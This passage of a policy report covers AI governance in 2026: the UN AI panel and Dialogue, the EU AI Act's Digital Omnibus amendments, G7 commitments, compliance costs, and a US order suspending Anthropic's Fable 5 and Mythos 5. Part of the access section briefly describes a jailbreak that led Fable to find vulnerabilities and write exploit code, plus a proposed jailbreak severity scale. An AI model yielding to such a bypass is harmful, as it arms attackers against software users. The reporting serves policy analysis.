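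This is a good argument for having held the first meeting, but it will be weaker if the second one produces the same kind of summary. The next Dialogue is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. Under resolution 79/325, the co-chairs must also hold consultations in which governments try to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. Governments would then have to accept a text themselves, which they did not have to do in Geneva. The result will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027, when states can also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

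Even an agreed text would probably not be binding. It could still be useful if it were specific enough for others to notice when a government ignored it. For example, it could ask states to report serious incidents to one another within a set time. Aneja and Gupta's criticism would be hard to answer if the text only repeated the four points from Geneva.

### The comparison with the UN's climate panel

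The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence used the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as one model for the AI panel, which it hoped would inform the Dialogue much as the IPCC informs the yearly UN climate conference. Both panels review existing research for governments without telling them what to do.

Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, as Tucker and colleagues point out, but resolution 79/325 contains no such step for the AI panel. Developing countries wanted governments to have some way to guide the panel, but richer countries opposed this, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Keeping governments out protects the authors from political editing. But because no government has endorsed anything in the AI panel's report, governments can dispute it in later negotiations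 more easily than they can dispute a sentence about climate science that they have approved.

The IPCC takes six to seven years to complete each round of assessment, which leaves time for extensive review. An AI panel working at this speed would describe models that were no longer in use. Members of the UN's AI panel therefore have to publish sooner and with less checking. They also have less access to evidence than climate scientists, who can measure temperatures without an oil company's permission, because much of the evidence about frontier models belongs to the companies that build them.

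The AI panel differs most from the IPCC in what happens after it reports. At the climate conference, governments negotiate under treaties they have ratified, and they can use the IPCC's findings to argue over existing obligations. The Global Dialogue has no such treaty. If the AI panel finds that a safeguard does not work, the EU can act under its own law, but the UN's members have no agreed procedure for responding together.

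## Weighing safety rules against innovation

A developer that has to test a model for longer or keep better records has less time and money for its next product. The EU, the G7 and the UN all promise both safety and innovation, but they mean different things by innovation. The EU mostly means European companies building and selling AI, while the G7 increasingly uses the word for the use of AI by businesses and public services. At the UN it usually means development and poorer countries' chances of taking part at all.

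### Graded duties, small firms and sandboxes

The AI Act's duties vary with risk, so most of the burden falls on few companies. For its cost estimates, the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) assumes that 5% to 15% of companies developing AI must meet the Act's requirements.

Small firms can also document a high-risk system on a simplified form and run a quality management system that suits their size. In 2026 the EU extended much of this relief to "small mid-caps", firms that have outgrown the definition of a small business. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, these firms have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million.

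The relief on fines does not apply to companies that develop general-purpose models. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million that breaks the rules for high-risk systems faces a maximum fine of €3 million, the lower of €15 million and 3% of turnover. If it broke the rules for general-purpose models, the higher figure would apply and the maximum would be €15 million.

The Act also provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tests an AI system under an authority's supervision for a limited time before release. The company and the authority agree on a plan, which can include tests in real conditions. A start-up with a tool for sorting job applications could learn whether its records satisfy the regulator before it has any customers. Every member state must have access to at least one working sandbox by 2 August 2027, a year later than legislators first intended.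 The AI Office may open another sandbox for the systems it supervises, where smaller firms would get priority.

### The Digital Omnibus

Pressure to loosen the Act came from several sources. The Commission later cited two 2024 reports on the EU economy, by the former Italian prime ministers Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta, for the view that accumulated rules had sometimes harmed competitiveness. National leaders called for simpler EU law three times in 2025, and in October they asked specifically for a digital package. Businesses of all sizes and public authorities wanted more time for the high-risk rules, because the technical standards were late and many countries had not yet appointed their supervisors. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, gives the same two delays as the background to the proposal.

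In one consultation, 77.5% of companies developing AI named the timetable as their main difficulty. The Commission added that 52.5% of respondents to a second survey agreed. But in that survey, which drew 44 responses, more companies (75%) complained of ambiguous requirements and a lack of guidance.

The European Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025, alongside a separate one on data protection and other digital laws. It did not carry out an impact assessment. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) argues that the changes were technical and left no policy options worth comparing. This is hard to accept for a postponement, because a one-year delay and a two-year delay have different consequences for companies and for people whom a faulty recruitment tool rejects.

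Parliament and the Council kept the postponement but reversed or softened several other proposals.

| Subject | Original Act | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | From 2 August 2026 | Start depends on standards or other support, with a latest date | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2027 | The same mechanism, with more time | From 2 August 2028 |
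| Machine-readable marks on AI content from systems already on sale | By 2 August 2026 | By 2 February 2027 | By 2 December 2026 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Duty passes to the Commission and governments | Companies must support it but need not guarantee a level |
| Systems in high-risk fields that the provider considers exempt | Provider must register them | No registration | Provider must register them, with fewer details |
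| AI-generated sexual images without consent, and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |
| Enforcement for general-purpose models | From 2 August 2026 | No change | No change |

The European Parliament approved the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The Council gave its final approval later in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

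The new ban prohibits selling "nudification" apps, whose purpose is to undress people in photographs. It also prohibits selling a general image generator that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce nude images of people without their consent and lacks reasonable safeguards against this. Users break the ban only if they use a system to make such images. Developers can still sell tools that produce nude images with the consent of the person shown.

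Frontier developers gained very little from the Omnibus, since the European Commission began enforcing the rules that apply to them on schedule. The extra time went to companies that sell recruitment software, credit scoring or medical devices, including any that build these on a frontier model. The Commission estimated that the AI Office's extra supervisory work and the new sandbox would take 53 full-time staff.

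### Objections to the postponement

Consumer associations and other non-governmental organisations had told the Commission not to slow down, arguing that a delay would discourage companies from investing in compliance. Companies that hired lawyers and testers to be ready for August 2026 did spend money early without gaining an advantage over competitors that waited.

A transitional rule makes the delay permanent for some systems. The high-risk requirements do not apply to a system already on the market when they take effect, unless its design changes significantly. According to the EU amendment's recitals, a company that sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards. A recruitment tool released in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting the requirements. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August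 2030. The original Act had a similar rule, but the postponement gives companies 16 more months to use it. Most software changes often, so fewer tools may stay exempt than the rule allows, but companies would have a reason to avoid significant improvements.

Industry was not satisfied either. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies found the wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far. Some of that criticism concerned data protection law, not the AI Act. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the AI amendment "more cosmetic than real" because it allowed more time without reducing what Raposo considers excessive demands on high-risk systems. Her criticism is mostly right about the high-risk requirements, but less fair to the changes for machinery, which the amendment moves out of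 the Act's direct requirements and into the EU's machinery law, with equivalent safety rules to follow by August 2028.

### Pressure from the United States

American officials attacked the EU's digital rules throughout this period. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance warned an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. In August President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American companies. In November, days after the Commission had proposed the Omnibus, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested in Brussels that the United States could lower its steel and aluminium tariffs if the EU changed its digital rules. The Commission replied that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate business on its territory and that its rules treated all companies alike.

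Most of these attacks targeted the laws on online platforms and digital markets, though Vance was speaking about AI. Given the timing, American pressure may have strengthened the case for simplification inside the Commission, but the content of the Omnibus suggests that the pressure was not decisive. The EU postponed rules that many European manufacturers and software firms wanted to delay, but left in place the rules for general-purpose models, which affect American developers most.

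### The G7, from Hiroshima to Paris

By Kirton's count, G7 leaders made six commitments on AI at Hiroshima in May 2023, including one to take stock of the "opportunities and challenges" of generative AI. The count excludes the Hiroshima Code, the G7's most detailed text on dangerous models, because it came five months after the summit. At the 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, the leaders made 25 commitments on AI. They promised a risk-based approach and closer cooperation between their AI institutes, and they planned to help small firms adopt AI and to prepare workers for it.

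The G7 shifted its emphasis towards innovation at Kananaskis, Canada, on 17 June 2025. In their statement on AI for prosperity, the leaders called for faster adoption of AI in public services and small businesses, more energy for data centres, and partnerships with developing countries (G7 (2025)). They launched a contest for government AI projects and a "roadmap" to take small firms from being "AI-aware to being AI-powered". They now presented the Hiroshima Process mainly as a way to build customers' trust. Ministers met in Montréal that December and reported on shared AI tools for government (G7 (2025)).

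By Kirton's count, only eight of the Kananaskis commitments recognised any risk. That is 16% or 17% of the total, which he gives as 47 in most places and 49 in one, while his numbered list has 48 entries.

The 17% share (8 of 48 commitments) depends more on how Kirton labels the commitments than on how many there are. He counts a promise to help small firms use AI that respects intellectual property as a risk commitment, but not a later sentence on the need to respect intellectual property. He also leaves out promises to publicise the Reporting Framework and to identify "opportunities and challenges" in using AI. Including these three would raise the share to 11 of 48, or 23%. However, two of his eight are nearly the same sentence, one in the statement and one in its annex. None of the 48 mentions weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, so even 17% overstates how much attention the leaders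 gave to severe risks from frontier models.

Security returned in the G7 ministers' declaration of May 2026 in Paris, where it was the first of four priorities. The second was openness and adoption by small firms, and the others were the resource use of digital technology and the safety of children online. The ministers wanted a "pro-innovation approach" to the security risks they named and asked developers for no new precautions. They produced, among other things, a tool that helps small firms assess their readiness for AI and a common vocabulary for open models. They presented the vocabulary as a way to help adoption too, since unclear terms could "undermine trust". The G7's attention to severe risks had partly recovered by October, when the ministers also discussed loss of control, but the G7 still had no rule that would slow a release.

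### Innovation as development at the UN

Few UN members need to worry about a frontier developer's costs. Most members' main fear is that other countries will develop AI and they will have to accept whatever those countries offer. This is why the General Assembly emphasizes capacity, meaning skills, data, computing power and institutions.

Safety and innovation conflict less under this definition. Fixing a model that mistranslates medical terms into Tigrinya would be both an innovation and a safety measure, and so would training local doctors to check its output. The two still conflict if a safety rule elsewhere delays a useful model or makes it too expensive for a poor country's hospitals. The Assembly has not explained how governments should choose in such a case.

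### What compliance costs

The simplest argument against strict rules is that they cost money. In its original impact assessment, the Commission estimated that the high-risk rules would cost all providers together at most €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification. These figures assume that technical standards are available.

To find out how much more companies would pay without standards, the Commission asked firms that had joined its voluntary AI Pact. Of those who answered, 20% expected costs to rise by more than 80%, 13.3% expected a rise of 50% to 80%, and 26.7% a rise of 20% to 50%. The remaining 40% could not give a figure. The Commission derived an average increase of 34%, which matches this sum if one uses 80% for the top group and the midpoints for the other two:

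0.20 × 80% + 0.133 × 65% + 0.267 × 35% ≈ 34%.

Applying that to a total of €200 million to €600 million gives the Commission's extra cost of €68 million to €204 million a year. But this calculation assumes that companies that gave no figure expect no increase. The average among those that gave one is about 57%, which would mean €113 million to €340 million a year. Neither estimate is very reliable, because the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 15 or 30 companies.

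The Commission's estimate for small mid-caps seems to contain a plain mistake. It starts with 38,000 such firms, assumes that 41% use AI, that a third of those also develop it and that a tenth of the developers fall under the requirements. That gives

38,000 × 0.41 × 1/3 × 0.10 ≈ 520 firms,

but the Commission reports 1,250, about what results if one leaves out the 41%. With a saving of €2,000 each, the relief is worth about €1 million, not €2.5 million. Either amount is tiny for a continent. For the Omnibus on AI as a whole, the Commission projects savings of €297 million to €433 million. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) puts the savings from the entire digital package at up to €5 billion by 2029, so most of them would have to come from outside the AI Act.

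Even the highest of these totals, about €940 million a year, is roughly 0.1% of the €791 billion that the information and communications sector added to the EU economy in 2022. This percentage is a poor guide to the burden on an individual firm, though. According to TechRound's *Experts Comment*, assessing one high-risk system costs a six-figure sum, and critics object that a three-person start-up with a CV-screening tool faces the same requirements as a company with 10,000 employees. The simplified forms remove only part of the difference in burden.

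More firms may also be affected than the Commission assumed. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, classified 628 German AI start-ups and more than 2,400 uses of their technology, and found more high-risk start-ups than people commonly assume. If the same is true across the EU, the official totals are too low.

All these figures are for high-risk systems. To comply, a frontier developer pays mainly for evaluations, security and specialist staff, and it probably worries more about a delayed launch than about these costs.

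### Delayed launches and investment

In a February 2026 survey by ACT Online, 58% of developers in the EU and the United Kingdom said regulation had delayed their launches. Average losses were between €94,000 and €322,000 a year per firm, according to TechRound. The survey is evidence of frustration with regulation, but it does not isolate the effect of the AI Act. The Act's high-risk rules did not yet apply, the United Kingdom has no equivalent law, and companies may blame regulation for delays caused by their own mistakes.

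The best-known delays of large AI products in Europe also had other causes. Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features from European iPhones in 2024 and blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act. Meta paused its AI assistant in Europe the same year after the Irish data protection authority objected to its plans for training on users' posts. Both products arrived in Europe in 2025. These cases support the claim that EU regulation as a whole delays some products, but they provide little evidence about the effects of testing models for dangerous capabilities.

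Investment figures don't isolate the Act's effect either. Stanford University's AI Index put private AI investment in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom. The American economy is roughly eight times as large as the British one, but it attracted 24 times as much investment. Britain has no general AI law, so Europe's investment gap must have other important causes, such as the size of its capital markets and the lack of very large technology companies. The Act could still widen the gap. To measure that, researchers would need to compare similar firms inside and outside its scope after the main rules apply, which they now can't do until 2028 at the earliest.

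### Trust and legal certainty

Supporters of regulation reply that safety rules can increase demand for AI. In the UK government's *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online*, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, argued that people and businesses will benefit from AI only if they trust that companies develop it safely. The G7 ministers likewise called trustworthy AI a foundation for adoption. This is plausible for a hospital choosing diagnostic software, which could lose patients' confidence after one serious error, but less obvious for a chatbot that people already use without knowing which rules apply to it. Neither Kendall nor the ministers offered data showing that regulation had raised trust or that higher trust had led more people to use AI. The postponement has also delayed the best European test of this argument.

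The evidence for the value of legal certainty is better. When the Commission asked small and medium-sized firms about their difficulties with the Act, 30% named uncertainty about its scope and rules, and 18% named access to standards and guidance. Only 12% mentioned a lack of resources, and 8% bureaucracy or duplicated procedures. Larger firms had similar complaints. *Making digital regulation work* describes interviews with 23 European AI providers, including Mistral, and calls the timetable for applying the standards unrealistic for most organisations. These companies lacked the tests they needed to comply, which is a different problem from tests that are too strict.

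Companies in a country without an AI law face no uncertainty about what such a law means, as opponents can fairly point out, but they still have to guess how courts will apply older rules on liability and discrimination, and whether new legislation is coming. In the EU, the alternative to a single AI Act could also have been 27 national laws.

Regulators can sometimes make rules clearer without new legislation. In the survey of AI Pact members, 72% thought a single platform for guidance and compliance tools would be the most helpful measure, and the Commission has since opened one. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, a study based on 15 interviews and a workshop, looks for simplifications that the Act already allows. Frontier developers would probably benefit most from guidance on serious incidents and in-house models, two subjects that companies and the AI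 Office may soon dispute in court.

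## Who gets access to the most capable models

In June 2026, an American order cut off every customer in the world from two of the best models for nearly three weeks. The debate about innovation, however, assumes that companies and public services can get frontier models.

### How access became a matter for governments

Developers used to decide for themselves who could use their models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, traces the practice to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages so that people had time to study each version.

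In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. At first it gave the model only to selected companies and agencies, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software early. By June the users included health, power and water organisations in more than 15 countries, according to *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

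In the US, an executive order of 2 June asked developers to submit their models voluntarily for safety testing for 30 days before general release. Lobbying had reportedly cut this from 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A classified threshold determines which models the order covers, so outsiders cannot check whether the government applies it evenly. The order expressly ruled out a mandatory licence, but ten days later the government used its export control powers to stop the distribution of two models already on the market.

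### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was released for general use, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing partners. The order, which arrived on 12 June, barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

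Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that officials had learnt of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

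Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. All eight produced the same demonstration. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own product, and the government may have had worries it did not share. But if the tests were sound, the order did not keep this ability from attackers, who could get it from other models.

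The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it allowed selected US organisations to use Mythos again. *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos for its other partners, including those abroad.

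By then the company had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to future models and their safeguards, and to warn it quickly about serious jailbreaks.

It also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could use them in a real attack, and how easy they are to find. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same. A published scale would at least give governments a stated basis for acting, but companies that sell the models should not be the only ones to write it.

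Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law, but that this order did not meet that standard.

### The effect on allies

The order applied equally to allies and adversaries, covering a Chinese intelligence officer, a nurse in a French hospital and an Anthropic engineer with a Canadian passport. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the order did not exempt its foreign staff. The EU had secured an offer of access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but Chatham House reports that it lost this access within days.

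EU law did not help, because the Commission can have a dangerous model withdrawn from the European market but cannot make a company supply a model there. An American order of this kind could also obstruct the AI Office's right to test models, because a developer could not give European testers access without breaking American law.

The order also damaged the Trump administration's plan to promote American AI systems around the world. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* argues that the administration "set fire to its own strategy". Governments that already wanted "AI sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign AI, now had a concrete example of the risk of that dependence.

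### The Evian summit

G7 leaders met at Évian from 15 to 17 June, while both models were still offline. According to The Jerusalem Post, representatives of several countries raised the matter with American officials, mainly Lutnick, around the opening dinner. Diplomats described a plan to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models.

One diplomat said the trusted partners could be countries or companies. If France were a trusted partner, a small French water company might qualify for access automatically. But if Washington approved companies individually, it would decide which of its allies' businesses could defend themselves with the best tools.

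On the last day, the leaders held a working session with the heads of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, calls this a first for the G7. Companies from every G7 country took part, along with one from India. Bitter thinks the guest list suggests that members other than the United States did not want to depend on American firms.

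At his closing press conference, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that authoritarian regimes must not gain access to frontier models, but that democracies had to cooperate with one another. He said the leaders had agreed to work on a "platform" where democracies would set common standards and share what they learnt about security (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*). Ministers were to finish the work in September.

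RUSI was less impressed, reporting that the leaders did not discuss the American order with the companies and that the meeting produced nothing conclusive. The two accounts are compatible, because an agreement to build a platform for talks does not give anyone access to a model. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* presents "trusted partners" as the summit's compromise, but the leaders adopted nothing that went that far.

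#### What the leaders adopted

The G7 leaders adopted nine statements, on geopolitics, cancer, Ebola, international partnerships, critical materials, economic growth, migrant smuggling, drug trafficking and the safety of minors online. They addressed frontier AI in one paragraph of the *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026).

In that paragraph, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI with regulators, banks and technology companies. They also asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information "as appropriate" and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to one another. They did not mention trusted partners or access to models.

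Bitter also quotes a commitment to "impartial evaluations" and common standards for assessing AI models and algorithmic systems, which would be important if it applied to frontier models. Bitter does not give a source for the phrase, which does not appear in the growth statement. The most likely source is the statement on minors, the only one of the nine with a digital subject. Three weeks earlier, the G7's digital ministers had announced talks on a scientific initiative to evaluate the digital services that minors use. If the phrase belongs to that work, it concerns the effects of apps and chatbots on children and is not a G7 promise to test models for dangerous capabilities.

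### The state of the scheme at the end of 2026

The G7's digital ministers discussed frontier models again in October, but the group does not appear to have since published a list of trusted partners or criteria for becoming one.

The United States has a "trusted partner" programme that lets selected companies use new models before the public can. It grew out of the executive order of 2 June. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI gave only a small group of partners access to its GPT-5.6 models. Officials cleared a broad release in July. Constantin (2026) concluded in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that power had shifted from the companies to the government.

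In early August the administration reportedly completed a framework for such decisions but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank criticises the administration but accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that companies were eager to join the programme but confused about how it worked. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026), it was still unclear by mid-October whether the framework stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

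Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, citing The Telegraph, reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. In November the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technology and supply chains from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, which cites the Financial Times. The report does not describe the agreement as a way to share models. Allies' access therefore still depends on decisions that Washington can make and reverse case by case.

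### Chosen partners, European computers and capacity for all

The G7 discussed having the United States let others use its models, which would address this dependence fairly quickly because the models already exist. The United States would still control access. Al Majalla argues that such a scheme would sort Western countries into tiers, with some allies trusted more than others.

The EU is trying to build more of its own computing capacity. Its "AI factories" give start-ups, researchers and industry time on European supercomputers. Its planned "gigafactories" would be much larger and could train and run advanced models. The European Commission has also announced a Technological Sovereignty Package, including a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act to expand this infrastructure. Bitter counts the EU's InvestAI programme among several European efforts that together involve hundreds of billions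 of dollars.

These projects will take years and will remove only some of Europe's dependence. The chips will probably come from American companies such as Nvidia, and from manufacturing chains that run through Taiwan. Europe also needs cheap, reliable energy and companies that can use the computing power to build competitive models. It is therefore asking for access to American models while it builds an alternative, which seems sensible but gives it little leverage in the meantime.

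The UN Scientific Panel found that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power behind the world's leading AI supercomputers and China has roughly 15%, according to The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026). That leaves about a tenth for all other countries, including the entire EU. The Panel warned that poorer countries might be unable to build, inspect or audit the AI systems they increasingly rely on.

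The UN aims to increase every country's AI capacity, but it has little money for this. In 2024 its High-level Advisory Body proposed a global fund for AI that would collect money and donated resources such as computing time, but states have not set it up. The General Assembly's resolution on capacity does not oblige anyone to share technology.

The G7's AI Hub for Sustainable Development, launched under Italy's presidency, works with African countries to expand computing infrastructure and support start-ups. G7 ministers endorsed the hub again in May 2026, but their declaration did not specify any funding for it.

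Access and capacity can only partly replace each other. A country with good engineers and a new data centre could not use Mythos if an export order barred its citizens from access. A trusted partner with access but no trained staff would get a list of software flaws that nobody there could fix.

### The G7's vision of openness

Countries can also avoid asking for permission by using models whose weights anyone can download. Two weeks before the American order, G7 digital ministers adopted a non-binding document on such models. The Open Source Initiative, which promotes open-source software, had worked on it with them for three months.

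Developers use the word "open" loosely, so the G7 (2026) treats openness as a spectrum and proposes four labels. It says that communities of developers and users shape the term's meaning, and it asks anyone who calls a model open to specify which components are available.

| Label | What the developer releases free of charge | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Weights, code for running and training the model, all training data | Open source |
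| Open Source AI | The same, but with a detailed description of any data it cannot share | Open source |
| Open Weights AI | Weights and code for running the model | Open source |
| Weights Available AI | Weights and code for running the model | Restricts use, for example by purpose or country |

A hospital with an Open Weights model can adapt it and run it on its own computers, but cannot find out what data the developer trained it on. The licence for a Weights Available model might forbid the hospital's intended use. Most Weights Available models would also fail to qualify for the EU's open-source exemptions.

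Ministers listed "strategic digital autonomy" among the benefits of openness, along with value for money and adaptation to local needs. They also acknowledged security vulnerabilities, supply-chain risks and dual-use concerns, meaning that the same model can serve peaceful and harmful purposes. Their document helps buyers understand what is on offer, but it does not say when a model becomes too dangerous to publish. It leaves that decision to developers and national governments.

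The United States has not settled that question either. Its August framework leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The framework relies on voluntary cooperation, which suits American companies better than Chinese ones. Neither an EU recall nor an order like that of 12 June could reach copies of an open model that people had already downloaded.

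### Limiting dangerous capabilities or sharing the benefits

The strongest argument for restricting access is that repairing software can take longer than attacking it. A software company has to find a flaw, fix it and persuade its customers to install the update, while an attacker needs only one flaw that somebody has left open. Advanced models have already helped Mozilla repair hundreds of flaws in Firefox. Giving such models to defenders first lets them make repairs before attackers have similar tools.

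Restricting access is also easier to reverse than widening it. A government can widen access later if its fears prove exaggerated, but it cannot retrieve published weights or undo an attack on a power grid. According to Anthropic, whose account RUSI relays, a Chinese state-sponsored group built its own software around a commercially available model and automated most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025. RUSI takes this as a warning against concentrating on the newest closed models, because the attackers' skill and tools also mattered. It is still a reason for caution with a model that reduces the skill an attack requires.

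The case for sharing access is also practical. Hospitals and banks in different countries often run the same software, so a flaw in it can threaten all of them. Attackers can also enter a well-defended company through a foreign supplier with weaker security. Foreign safety institutes may find problems that American testers have missed. Chatham House argues that shutting out these institutes and allied governments weakens the evidence and trust that countries would need in a shared crisis, such as a financial crash involving AI.

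Restrictions may also fail to keep AI capabilities scarce. Countries that cannot rely on American models can use Chinese ones, and Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Others are developing regional models such as Latam-GPT. If Chinese and regional models replace American ones in hospitals and ministries, the United States will lose influence over how those countries use AI without stopping the technology from spreading.

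Governments can avoid much of this conflict by allowing different levels of access. Vetted defenders and testers can use a version with few safeguards for a limited period while the public uses a safer one, which is roughly what Anthropic was doing before 12 June. The evidence supports a short head start of this kind, but not selecting people by nationality, which shut out many of the defenders the head start was meant to help and many of the people best placed to find further flaws. RUSI asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and how those excluded can appeal. Neither the criteria nor an appeals process has so far been made public under the American arrangements.

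Access is harder to decide for countries that are not allies. A government that wants Mythos to protect its hospitals may also have an agency that breaks into other countries' networks, and no contract can reliably keep the model away from that agency. The United States is in a weak position to object, because Anthropic engineers reportedly help its National Security Agency use Mythos against adversaries. Defenders with access could still use what the model finds to send warnings and software updates to every affected country, without sharing the model itself. This would protect many hospitals fairly cheaply, but only those running software that somebody with access had chosen to examine.

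## The dispute over who should set international rules

Every government that wanted to use Mythos in the summer of 2026 depended on the US government, because no international body decides who may build, test or use such a model. Governments disagree about whether an international body should make these decisions, and those that want one disagree about who should belong to it.

### What governments want

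The United States objects most firmly to international control of AI. On 24 September 2025, its delegate told the UN Security Council that Americans "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. He argued that overregulation stifles innovation, encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* identifies the delegate as Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

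A body that could decide who may train a powerful model would be dangerous in the wrong hands, but the United States has also opposed bodies without that power. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the first members of the UN Scientific Panel, which only reviews research. The United States was the only G7 country to vote against the appointments, joined by Paraguay.

American officials prefer to choose their own partners. At a summit in Washington on 25 June 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg urged governments to pursue "innovation sovereignty" with other free-market economies, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He meant that a country should aim to contribute to future breakthroughs rather than try to control its whole technology supply chain. The timing was unfortunate because the American order of 12 June still barred foreigners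 from Anthropic's newest models.

China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with more say for developing countries. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September 2026 that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He criticised exclusive "small circles" that force countries to choose sides, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He also defended every country's right to choose its own AI products, which also helps Chinese companies sell theirs.

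Yet China has also founded its own organisation outside the UN. It proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Fu told the Council that it now exists in Shanghai and is the first intergovernmental organisation for AI. He invited all countries to join, but governments worried about American dominance may not want to replace it with Chinese influence.

China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). How much oversight it would accept is less clear. In Xinhua's account, Fu called for aligned standards and a framework based on broad consensus, but did not offer to let inspectors into Chinese data centres.

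The EU would like other countries to adopt its rules. When negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, the Council of the EU said the law "can set a global standard for AI regulation in other jurisdictions". Foreign legislatures may copy the law, or companies that must comply in Europe may find it cheaper to follow the same rules everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this spread of EU rules the "Brussels effect".

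The second mechanism should work fairly well for severe risks, because precautions against them are hard to limit to Europe. A company can label AI-generated pictures for European users alone, but it cannot secure a model's weights against theft only in Europe, and a dangerous ability that testers find there is also present when the model is used elsewhere. However, the mechanism depends on companies wanting European customers enough to comply, and it gives countries outside the EU no vote on the rules.

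Many developing countries object to having no vote, whoever makes the rules. At the 2025 Council meeting, Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism". Algeria's foreign minister pointed out that Africa has 18% of the world's population but 1% of its capacity to store and process data, and refused to let the continent become a "lab rat". Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, wanted a global framework to limit the power of "a few countries and private companies", and Panama's foreign minister asked for international regulation of how companies develop and deploy AI. These governments agree that they should have an equal say, but they do not agree on how strict the rules should be.

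### The call of 21 September 2026

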